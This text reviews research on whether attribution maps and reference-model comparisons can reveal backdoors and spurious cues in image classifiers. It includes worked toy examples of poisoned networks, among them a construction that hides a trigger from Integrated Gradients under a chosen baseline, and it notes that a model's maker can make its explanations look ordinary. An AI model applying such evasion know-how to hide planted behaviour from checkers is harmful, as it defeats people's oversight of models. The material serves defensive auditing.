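The inactive-unit argument concerns particular units, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies wherever the behaviour sits in the network. The limit covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

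The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance δ of its current value, and has to choose between two possible answers after seeing only the attributions. For example, does the output stay flat or rise? The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is how often the user correctly recognises a rising model, and specificity is how often they correctly recognise a flat one, each measured on the model that is hardest for the user. Someone who recognises at least 90% of rising models can't be sure of recognising more than 10% of flat ones, and guessing "rising" at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

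Suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, with value 0.5 and baseline 0. Model A outputs 1 for every value from 0.4 to 0.6, while model B's output rises from 0 to 2 over the same range and is 1 at 0.5. By completeness, the pixel's score in each model is f(0.5) − f(0). Each function can take any shape between 0 and 0.4, so f(0) can be 1 in both models. Both scores are then zero, even though B is very sensitive to the pixel. If f(0) were 0 in both models instead, both scores would be 1.

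The theorem's two main conditions are that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about and that the set of possible models includes the bent functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The first condition excludes the corner pixel in the two-pixel illustration when the baseline is black, because the pixel already equals its baseline. There Integrated Gradients gives zero for any model, so the score is uninformative anyway. A white baseline exposed the first poisoned model, but an attacker can use the same kind of bend to defeat it:

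f(x, t) = x + 20·ReLU(t − 0.5) − 40·ReLU(t − 0.75)

When x is 1, this model outputs 6 if the corner is light grey (t = 0.75) and 1 if the corner is black or white. On the input (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the corner an attribution of zero from either baseline, because t contributes the same amount at both ends of the path.

The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether the scores could identify which features the output was sensitive to. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records, but on images every method was close to guessing.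 These tests involved small changes to single pixels, so they don't measure how well maps find a visible sticker. But they suggest that a pixel's low score on an ordinary image is poor evidence that the pixel is harmless.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a group of p pixels can raise the output by ε, the user draws n random settings of those pixels within a distance δ and checks whether the output ever rises. If the output can't change faster than L times the largest change in any pixel, the chance of detecting an effect of that size is at least about

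1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

For ten pixels, with L = 1, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output, about 20,000 runs give a detection rate of roughly 90%. That is practical for a checker who suspects a particular watermark. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. By the same formula, 20 pixels would take about 210 million runs.

No method that works for every such model can do much better, even if it also sees the gradient at each input it tries. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and hides a narrow peak, much like a backdoor with a precise trigger, in a cube the method is unlikely to query. Everywhere else, the outputs and gradients match those of a harmless model.

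Triggers may be easier to find in real networks. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue that maps of single images can't identify a backdoor when nobody knows whether the trigger is present. They instead build one picture for each class by averaging gradients over a batch of images, adding the result to the picture and repeating this hundreds of times. In three VGG-16 networks with backdoors, the picture for the attacker's chosen class contained a recognisable trace of the trigger, such as a Nike logo in the picture for "castle". This method couldn't find the trigger in the first poisoned toy model if the corner were black in every image, because the slope for t would always be zero. The results suggest that gradients from ordinary images can lead to some real triggers, but the test was small and used only visible triggers.

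A checker who has the weights can also alter the network instead of the image. In the first poisoned toy model, raising the unit's bias from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the network output 6 on the ordinary image (1, 0). *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) similarly found that deliberately chosen changes to the neurons of trained networks brought out the planted behaviour without the trigger.

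Iwahana and colleagues used clean images to calculate, for each class, the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would move all the images into that class. In networks with any of six kinds of backdoor, the attacker's class needed an unusually small shift. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that shift was at least 2.35 standard deviations below the average for all classes, while the smallest shift in a clean network was 1.48 below. They set the detection threshold at 2. On TinyImageNet, the smallest shift in a clean network was 2.45 below average, so they had to raise the threshold to 3.5. A buyer without clean networks would have little basis for choosing a threshold.

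## Comparing a poisoned model with clean ones

Someone with a suspect network and some clean ones can compute attribution maps of the same images for each network and look for differences. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the maps of one poisoned network and one clean one by eye. Denain and Steinhardt measured the differences, using 24 altered networks and 12 clean ones.

### A sandal labelled as a sneaker

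Bhagoji and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes in ten classes. Ten participants jointly trained a three-layer convolutional network in two runs. All ten were honest in one run, while in the other, one participant planted the error described earlier, in which the network labels one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After the third round of training in that run, the shared network gave that answer with high confidence.

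They then computed maps for both networks with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Guided Backprop, DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradient saliency. They call the two sets of maps "nearly visually indistinguishable" and take this as a further sign that such methods are fragile. They argue that the maps look alike because the attacker's changes to the weights were small and targeted, so both networks still use almost the same parts of the image.

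Bhagoji and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for the sandal itself. According to the caption in the conference version, the honest network labels the image a sandal and the poisoned one labels it a sneaker. The text calls it a randomly chosen "auxiliary" sample, the paper's term for images that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. The choice of image matters because the units behind a planted behaviour may be inactive on ordinary images, so similar maps for those would be no surprise. A longer version of the paper adds maps of ordinary images, and there too Bhagoji and colleagues saw no significant difference.

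The two networks give different outputs for the sandal picture, so the attacker's change is having an effect. If the maps look alike even for that picture, they are unlikely to look suspicious for any other. This is troubling because a buyer would almost never have the one picture that the attacker chose.

Still, the evidence is thin. It comes from one pair of small networks and one attacked image, and Bhagoji and colleagues compared the maps by eye without measuring the distance between them. They also didn't show maps from a second clean network, so we can't tell how much the maps from two clean networks would have differed. If clean networks' maps differ even less than these did, a program might have detected the poisoning where a person couldn't. If they differ more, the poisoned and clean networks' maps may have matched closely because both training runs started from the same random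 weights. Bhagoji and colleagues don't report whether they did.

The six methods are also not independent tests. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backprop and DeConvNet give similar maps for different classes even within one network. For Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Bhagoji and colleagues cite the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, which suggests that they used the rule with β = 0. That rule also gives similar maps for different classes. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so its map of a shoe on a black background is blank outside the shoe for any network. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have no built-in reason to produce similar maps.

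The image also contains no sticker, so both networks have only the sandal's straps and sole as evidence. A map with the signs removed shows where that evidence is but not which class it supports. A useful control would have been to compare two maps from the clean network, one explaining "sandal" and one explaining "sneaker". If those looked alike, the methods could hardly have revealed that the poisoned network had switched from one class to the other.

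A numerical comparison could have revealed the switch. Let D be the difference between the two logits:

D(x) = f_sneaker(x) − f_sandal(x)

Suppose the clean network gives "sandal" a probability of 95% and "sneaker" 5%, and the poisoned one reverses these probabilities. D is then about −2.9 in the clean network and 2.9 in the poisoned one. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores for D add up to D(x) − D(x₀). If both networks give the black baseline the same D, the totals must differ by about 5.9. Spread over the sandal's 300 pixels, this difference averages about 0.02 per pixel, which could easily be invisible in a picture, especially if the software scales each map to its own maximum. Adding up the scores would reveal the difference, but so would comparing the labels the two networks predict.

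### Twelve clean reference models

Denain and Steinhardt supplied the missing control, a reference set of normal models. They call a model anomalous if it differs from this set, and they ask whether explanations of the model also differ. They compared 12 clean ResNet-50 networks with 24 altered models, six of which had backdoors. Some of the others were trained on data that lacked certain classes or on photographs with blurred faces.

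For the model-level test they took 50 photographs from ImageNet. Let E(f, x) be the explanation that a method produces for model f and image x, and let d be a measure of the distance between two pictures. The anomaly score of f is its average distance from the reference models:

s(f) = (1/50) Σₓ (1/12) Σᵣ d(E(f, x), E(r, x))

where x runs over the 50 images and r over the 12 references. Each reference model gets a score in the same way, from its distances to the other references. The method flags a suspect as anomalous if its score is higher than the scores of all 12 references.

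The rule requires no labelled examples of tampering and no guess about what the tampering looks like. It does need to be applied with care, because a reference model's distance from itself is zero. Suppose there are only three references, A, B and C. The distance is 0.4 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. The suspect is 0.36 from each of them.

| Model | Score without the distance to itself | Score with it |
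|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Reference B | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Reference C | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Suspect | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The suspect looks unremarkable when the zeros are excluded, but including them makes it the most anomalous of the four. The effect is much smaller with 12 references, where including the zero lowers each reference's score by a twelfth, or about 8%, though that could still matter if the scores of clean models are close together. Denain and Steinhardt do not say whether they excluded the zeros.

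### Caricatures

Besides Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, Denain and Steinhardt tested Caricatures, which are not attribution maps. A Caricature is a new image that exaggerates whatever one layer of the network responds to in the original. If h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in that layer, the method searches for an image x′ that makes

h(x′) · h(x)

as large as possible. The search usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step, following the gradient. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives three units the activations 3, 1 and 0, and the units respond to fur, ears and wheels. The quantity to maximise is then 3 times the fur activation plus the ear activation. The search produces a picture with a great deal of fur and some ears. The wheel unit has no weight, so the search has no reason to add wheels.

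A Caricature shows what a whole layer has extracted from the image, whichever class the network chose, which may be an advantage when comparing models. It doesn't score individual pixels, so it doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered to the network's answer.

### How many altered models the methods flagged

The table gives the number of backdoored models that each method flagged. The last column gives the calculated probability of getting at least that many flags by chance if all six models were clean.

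| Method | Backdoored models flagged, out of 6 | Probability of at least as many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 33% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2.5% |
| Guided Backprop | 4 | 0.5% |
| Caricatures | 6 | 0.005% |

To see where these probabilities come from, start with one clean suspect. Together with the references, there are 13 scores, and if the suspect was trained in the same way as the others, each of the 13 is equally likely to be the highest. So the suspect exceeds all 12 references about once in 13 times, or 7.7% of the time, without any tampering. With six clean suspects there are 18 scores, and the chance that the highest belongs to a suspect is 6/18, or a third. For at least three flags, the three highest scores must all belong to suspects:

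6/18 × 5/17 × 4/16 ≈ 0.025

These figures are approximate because each suspect is compared with twelve references, while each reference is compared with only the other eleven. If the zeros went into the averages, lucky flags would be more common than the table implies.

One detection in six is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients can detect backdoors, since six clean models would produce at least one flag about a third of the time. The Guided Backprop results are unlikely to be due to luck, and the Caricatures results are very unlikely to be. But six models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even a method that detects all six could, at the usual 95% confidence level, miss more than 40% of such models in the long run. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop differ by only one model.

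Guided Backprop flagged four backdoored models and Integrated Gradients flagged one, which is odd because Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms and Guided Backprop fails the weight test. A likely reason is that training a backdoor into a whole network can change the layers that detect features, and Guided Backprop depends mainly on those layers. Its maps are also less noisy. When noise already makes the maps of two clean networks differ almost everywhere, tampering hardly raises the score. Denain and Steinhardt used the software's default baseline for Integrated Gradients, and the method might have done better with a different one.

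Caricatures may have done well for a similar reason. They depend on everything a layer responds to, while an attribution map traces one output back to the pixels. The search also moves through many images other than the photograph, and some may activate units in earlier layers that the photograph leaves inactive. Part of the inactive-unit argument would then not apply to Caricatures, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

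No method flagged the models with missing classes or those trained on blurred faces. This gives some reassurance about the zeros, because if the reference scores had been much too low, nearly normal models would have been flagged too. It also shows how much the test depends on the choice of images. If a checker draws 50 photographs at random from 1,000 equally common classes, the chance that any of them belongs to one particular class is 4.9%. Even if one does, the score averages it with 49 others on which the model may be normal. A model trained without a class could therefore differ sharply from the references on photographs of that class and still get an ordinary score.

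The methods did detect larger changes, such as adversarial training (adding adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them) or a strong reliance on shape, but a buyer might welcome either of these. A flag therefore shows only that a model's explanations are unusual, not whether the cause is harmful. The low probabilities in the table don't settle this either, because they rule out luck but not some other difference in how the backdoored models were prepared.

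False alarms would be the bigger problem in practice. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and that a method detects two thirds of them, as Guided Backprop did. It would flag six or seven backdoored models and about 76 clean ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. That could be acceptable for a first screening if the buyer has a better test for the flagged models, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse a supplier.

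### The choice of distance measure

The counts also depend on d, the measure of distance between two pictures. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the comparison with different measures, the number of models that each method flagged changed. A count such as three out of six therefore describes a method combined with a particular distance measure, not Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop alone.

A row of four pixels shows how this can happen. A clean model used as the reference has the map (1, 0, 0, 0). Another clean model highlights the neighbouring pixel instead, so its map is (0, 1, 0, 0). A poisoned model highlights the same pixel as the reference but also gives a lower score to the last pixel, so its map is (1, 0, 0, 0.5).

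One way to compare the maps is to take the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers. Another is to average neighbouring pixels in pairs first, which turns the maps into (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25).

| Distance from the reference | Pixel by pixel | After averaging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1.41 | 0 |
| Poisoned model | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The clean model looks almost three times as anomalous as the poisoned one when the maps are compared pixel by pixel, but after averaging, only the poisoned one looks anomalous. Real maps from clean networks often have small shifts of this kind, so a measure that tolerates them seems sensible. But averaging over larger areas would also hide a one-pixel trigger. Perceptual measures, which compare how a separate trained network responds to two pictures, also tolerate small shifts, but that network has learned from photographs, which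 attribution maps don't much resemble.

Averaging over the whole image dilutes a local difference. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.8% of an image of 224 by 224. If the maps of two clean models differ by 0.10 per pixel on average, and a poisoned model's map differs from a clean one by 0.10 outside the patch and 0.50 inside it, the average difference rises only from 0.100 to 0.103. A checker could instead divide the image into regions and record the largest regional difference. The largest of many differences is also higher than the average when both models are clean, so the clean reference models must be compared with each other in the same way.

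Trying several measures and reporting the one that gives the clearest result can raise the false-alarm rate. With 12 references, each measure has about a one in 13 chance of flagging a clean model. With three measures, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 23%, depending on how often they flag the same clean models.

### The same comparison on triggered images

Denain and Steinhardt also used the anomaly scores to detect abnormal inputs. For each altered model, they chose a set of normal images and a set of abnormal ones, on which the alteration affects the model's behaviour. For a backdoored model, the abnormal images are those that contain the trigger. They scored each image by how much the altered model's explanation of it differed from the reference models' explanations, and checked whether the abnormal images scored higher.

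They reported the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC that Zech and colleagues calculated for their pneumonia detector. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three triggered images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

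The attribution methods scored between 94% and 100% on the triggered images, but in the model-level test, Integrated Gradients flagged one backdoored model in six. The two-pixel models from the previous section show how both results can occur. The clean model outputs x, and the poisoned one outputs x + 10·ReLU(t − 0.5), where t is the trigger pixel. For the ordinary image (1, 0), both models have the plain gradient map (1, 0), so the distance between the maps is zero. For the triggered image (1, 1), the clean model's map is (1, 0) and the poisoned model's is (1, 10), so the distance is 10. A detector that compares the two models' maps would separate triggered from ordinary images perfectly, but it could never flag the poisoned model from ordinary images alone.

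The model-level test compares the suspect model's score with the scores of 12 other networks, each with its own peculiarities. The input-level test compares the scores of triggered and normal images within the suspect model. If that model's maps are slightly unusual for every image, all its images score a little higher and their ranking stays the same. A method can therefore flag a backdoored model and still fail to pick out the images that trigger the backdoor.

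Even a detector with a high AUROC can be of little use when triggered images are rare. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks triggered images above normal ones, but not how many it catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If the scores of triggered and normal images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 94% catches only about 45% of triggered images when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Real scores may be distributed differently, so anyone planning to use such a detector should measure its detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can accept.

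A simpler test for a checker with 12 clean models is to run the suspicious image through them and compare the labels. If the suspect model calls a stop sign a speed-limit sign and the clean models all call it a stop sign, the checker has a strong warning without computing any maps. Clean models disagree on some difficult photographs, so comparing labels would produce false alarms too. But it takes less computation than making maps, so the checker should try it first, and the maps would have to do better to justify the extra work. Lin and colleagues tested a separate question, whether the map of a triggered image points to the trigger.

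### A procedure with reference models

For a buyer with access to clean models, the comparison could run as follows:

1. Collect reference models with the same architecture, training data and training procedure as the suspect, each started from different random weights. Keep a few more clean models aside.
2. Choose the attribution method, its settings, the images and the distance measure before computing any map of the suspect.
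3. Choose a class to explain for each image, for example its true label, and use it for every model. Otherwise two maps may differ only because they explain different classes.
4. Compare the labels that the models give to every image. A disagreement is worth investigating before anyone looks at a map.
5. Compute the maps for all models with the same software, and keep the raw scores as well as the pictures.
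6. Calculate each reference's average distance from the other references, leaving out its distance from itself, and the suspect's average distance from all of them.
7. Record the suspect's rank. If it exceeds every reference, find out which images contribute most to its score.
8. Put the clean models from step 1 through the same test, along with a model in which the buyer has planted a known backdoor.

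The controls in the last step show whether the test works for this architecture and these images. If the test misses the known backdoor, its failure to flag the suspect is little evidence that the suspect is clean. If it flags most of the extra clean models, something is wrong with the references. A model trained on images with the same stickers but correct labels would provide a further control. If it scores as high as the backdoored model, the test is responding to the stickers in the training data and not to the planted behaviour.

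The number of references limits how strong the evidence can be. With n references, a clean suspect scores higher than all of them about once in n + 1 times, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 99 references. The checker could instead fit a bell curve to the scores of 12 references and calculate how unusual the suspect is, but this calculation depends on the far end of the curve, and 12 scores provide little information about it.

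Computing the maps takes far less computation than training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A suspect, 12 references and 50 images require 650 maps, which would take 32,500 backward passes using Integrated Gradients with 50 steps per map. Denain and Steinhardt have published the weights of all 36 of their models, together with the images, explanations and anomaly scores, so a buyer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 could begin with 12 existing references. If the supplier trained the suspect differently, for instance for longer or with other ways of cropping the photographs, the match would be imperfect, and the suspect might get a high score for that reason alone.

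Choosing the images is harder. Random photographs represent ordinary use fairly, but they may all leave the planted behaviour inactive. A buyer who suspects a particular kind of trigger can add images that contain it, such as road signs with stickers of various colours, and run them through the reference models too. This may let the planted behaviour affect the maps, but the poor results of the input-level test suggest that the maps may still not reveal it. If the buyer has guessed the trigger correctly, the predicted labels will probably reveal the backdoor before the maps do.

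A model's maker can also train it so that its attribution maps look ordinary. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can manipulate pictures made by optimisation, which include Caricatures.

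## Looking for a fault whose cue is unknown

A buyer without reference models can look through a suspect model's maps for anything that seems wrong. Most experiments on whether people can do this use spurious cues, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, rather than planted triggers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test images often contain the spurious cue too. An attacker keeps the trigger out of the images that the buyer sees, so a spurious cue should be easier to find. If people can't find an unknown spurious cue, they would probably do no better with an unknown trigger, but success with spurious cues may not carry over to triggers.

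### Judging a model by its maps or by its labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model later receives. They tested 15 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, DeConvNet, LIME, SHAP and two versions of LRP.

To create a fault in the training data, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small network trained on these images got 97% right when shown the backgrounds alone, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Most methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A more lenient comparison, which weights the ideal map by the method's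 own map of the empty background, gave every method at least 0.78. One of those two SmoothGrad variants scored highest, at 0.98, so this comparison may mostly reward maps that stay the same when the animal is removed. Still, the usual methods put much of their emphasis on the background.

Attribution maps did less well with wrong labels. After flipping 10% of the training labels, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. The maps were similar, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Attribution maps may therefore also miss targeted poisoning, which teaches a network wrong labels for particular images.

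They also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and one kind of map (plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was normal, and one had learned to recognise each breed by its background. The others had a randomised last layer, had been trained on random labels, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data.

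Participants firmly rejected the last three, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, and few mentioned the maps. The background model was harder to judge because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its labels gave little sign of the fault. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but they didn't clearly reject the model. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for the normal model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median of 3, and the background model's average was slightly higher (3.05 compared with 2.81).

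A backdoored model would be even harder to judge, because the buyer's images wouldn't contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues do caution that people can easily check whether a dog is labelled correctly. Participants might have paid more attention to the maps in a task they knew nothing about.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

In that study, the researchers knew which cue to measure. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the person checking the model doesn't know the cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

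To make sure that a model relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score for the cue's class j:

score = P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

This score is the share of images that the model relabels as class j once the cue is added. They counted a model as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Researchers measure a backdoor's success rate the same way, by adding the trigger to images of other classes and counting how many get the attacker's label. The spurious models therefore behave much like backdoored ones, which makes this study more relevant to tampering than its title suggests.

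They then compared maps using SSIM:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. It should be high.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the maps of a spurious model and a normal one for an image without the cue. If it is high, nothing in the maps would warn the user.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the maps of a normal model and a spurious one for an image with the cue. If it is high, the normal model will look as though it relies on the cue too.

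The table gives the results for bone age. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored within 0.04 of the plain gradient throughout.

| Measure | Plain gradient, tag | Guided Backprop, tag | Plain gradient, blur | Guided Backprop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag when the image contained one, but they didn't highlight the blur, even in blurred images. A buyer should expect them to also miss triggers that cover the whole photograph, such as the colour filters in the TrojAI models.

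False alarms were common. When Adebayo and colleagues compared normal models' maps of tagged images with the ideal map, the similarity was above 0.4 for every method, although these models ignored the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of the models that relied on the tag (0.71). This may be partly because printed letters have sharp edges, which often show up in gradient maps whatever the network has learned. A buyer who suspects a tag would therefore do better to paste it onto some images and check the labels instead of the maps, which is how the spurious score is calculated.

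The evidence on unknown cues is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of images without the cue would not alert anyone. By their own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means that two maps are only weakly similar. The plain gradient maps of normal and spurious models scored 0.37 for the tag and 0.28 for the blur, so they did differ. The comparison lacks the same figure for two normal models, so it can't show whether this difference exceeds the usual variation. Only Guided Backprop, with 0.75 and 0.64, gave maps that were clearly alike.

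Their study of 200 people provides more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others were not, and all rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score reacts to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

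| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions rated the spurious model 4, while those who also saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 3. But a 3 means undecided, and a warning about spurious cues didn't lower it. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, and TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has already thought of.

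### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures are hard to interpret. SSIM has no natural value that means "no information", and other kinds of explanation need other similarity functions, whose results can't be compared with SSIM. They demonstrate this using made-up explanations for a model that tells hearts from ovals and relies on a stripe. Perfect maps got a K-SSD of 1.00, and maps of pure random noise got 0.97. But Adebayo and colleagues report an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images. The two teams presumably calculated it differently, which supports the objection that an SSIM value is hard to interpret on its own.

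Cardozo and colleagues replace the similarity function with a classifier that takes the place of the human reader. For each cue they:

1. train 100 models that rely on the cue and 100 that don't, each from different random weights;
2. compute explanations from 70 models of each kind and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from;
3. test the classifier on new images and the remaining 60 models.

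The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the classifier always recognises a model that relies on the cue. The random maps scored 0.51, as expected.

The idea comes from information theory. If P₁ is the distribution of explanations from models that rely on the cue, and P₀ the distribution from models that don't, the lowest average loss any classifier can reach, in bits, is

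loss = 1 − D(P₁, P₀)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With identical distributions, the classifier loses a full bit per explanation, which amounts to tossing a coin. Real classifiers usually fell short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of estimating D.

The tests covered Integrated Gradients, the identification of influential training images, and a concept-extraction method. They used two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room). The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

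| Images and cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Integrated Gradients did best on 3dshapes and influential training images did best on dSprites. Surprisingly, the classifier scored 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes from Integrated Gradients maps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing suspicious in the maps. A map can evidently carry information about a fault in a form that people don't notice. There is a hint of this in the 2020 study too. For pictures of clothing, plain gradient maps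 from a clothing classifier and a digit classifier looked alike (SSIM 0.70), but their pixel rankings were unrelated.

Nobody had pointed out the cue in the image, but the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on it, so this result does not show that a program could find an unknown cue in a buyer's model. To use this method, a buyer would have to guess the cue and train dozens of models on it. Spurious cues may also leave more traces in the maps of ordinary images than backdoors do. A model that can recognise a class by a stripe may learn the shape of that class less well, whereas a model with a backdoor still has to classify clean images of every class, and the units that carry the backdoor may be inactive on all of those images.

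### Tags, lines and shadows in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested which of six methods best reveals a cue that is present in the image. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted shadow at the bottom to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images that showed the disease, and to none of the others. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so a model that relied on it scored better on the test. When every diseased image had the cue, the AUC was almost 1.

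Five of the six methods were applied to a ResNet-50: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which alters an X-ray so that it would get the opposite diagnosis. The sixth, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It produces a map for each disease and then makes its diagnosis from the maps with a simple logistic regression, so the maps are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

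Sun and colleagues used two measures on up to 100 images per test. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall in the highest-scoring 10% of the map. Random maps would average 0.1. The second is the correlation between an image's maps with and without the cue, which should be low if the model relies on the cue.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, and a patch can cover a small tag but not a long thin line. Only Attri-Net's maps showed the lines in a way a person could interpret. Guided Backprop was about equally sensitive whether or not the training images had contained the cue.

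That last comparison is less damning than it sounds because the test includes only images whose diagnosis changes when the cue is added. Even in a model that never saw the cue in training, the cue must have affected the diagnosis of those images, so a map that highlights it isn't wrong. The study also didn't include LRP or Integrated Gradients, and it had no human readers. Its measures use the cue's known position, so they show whether the evidence is in the map, not whether a doctor would spot it.

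For a buyer, SHAP is the more useful of the two winners because it works on a finished model, whereas Attri-Net would require the supplier to deliver a different kind of network. Attri-Net does have one advantage when the cue is unknown, because it can also summarise what it has learned about a disease without reference to any one patient. In *Attri-Net* (2024), the summary for an enlarged heart contained the legible text "CXR-ROOM1", the tag the researchers had added to the training images.

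### When people have found an unknown cue

The best evidence that maps can help comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 1,150 people. Participants were asked to predict a model's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. In one experiment, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, but participants weren't told this. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps.

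In the last round, people who had seen no maps were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps and about 78% for those who had seen occlusion or SmoothGrad maps. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the model and did no better than people without maps. So participants had used the content of the attribution maps to work out an unknown cue, at least roughly.

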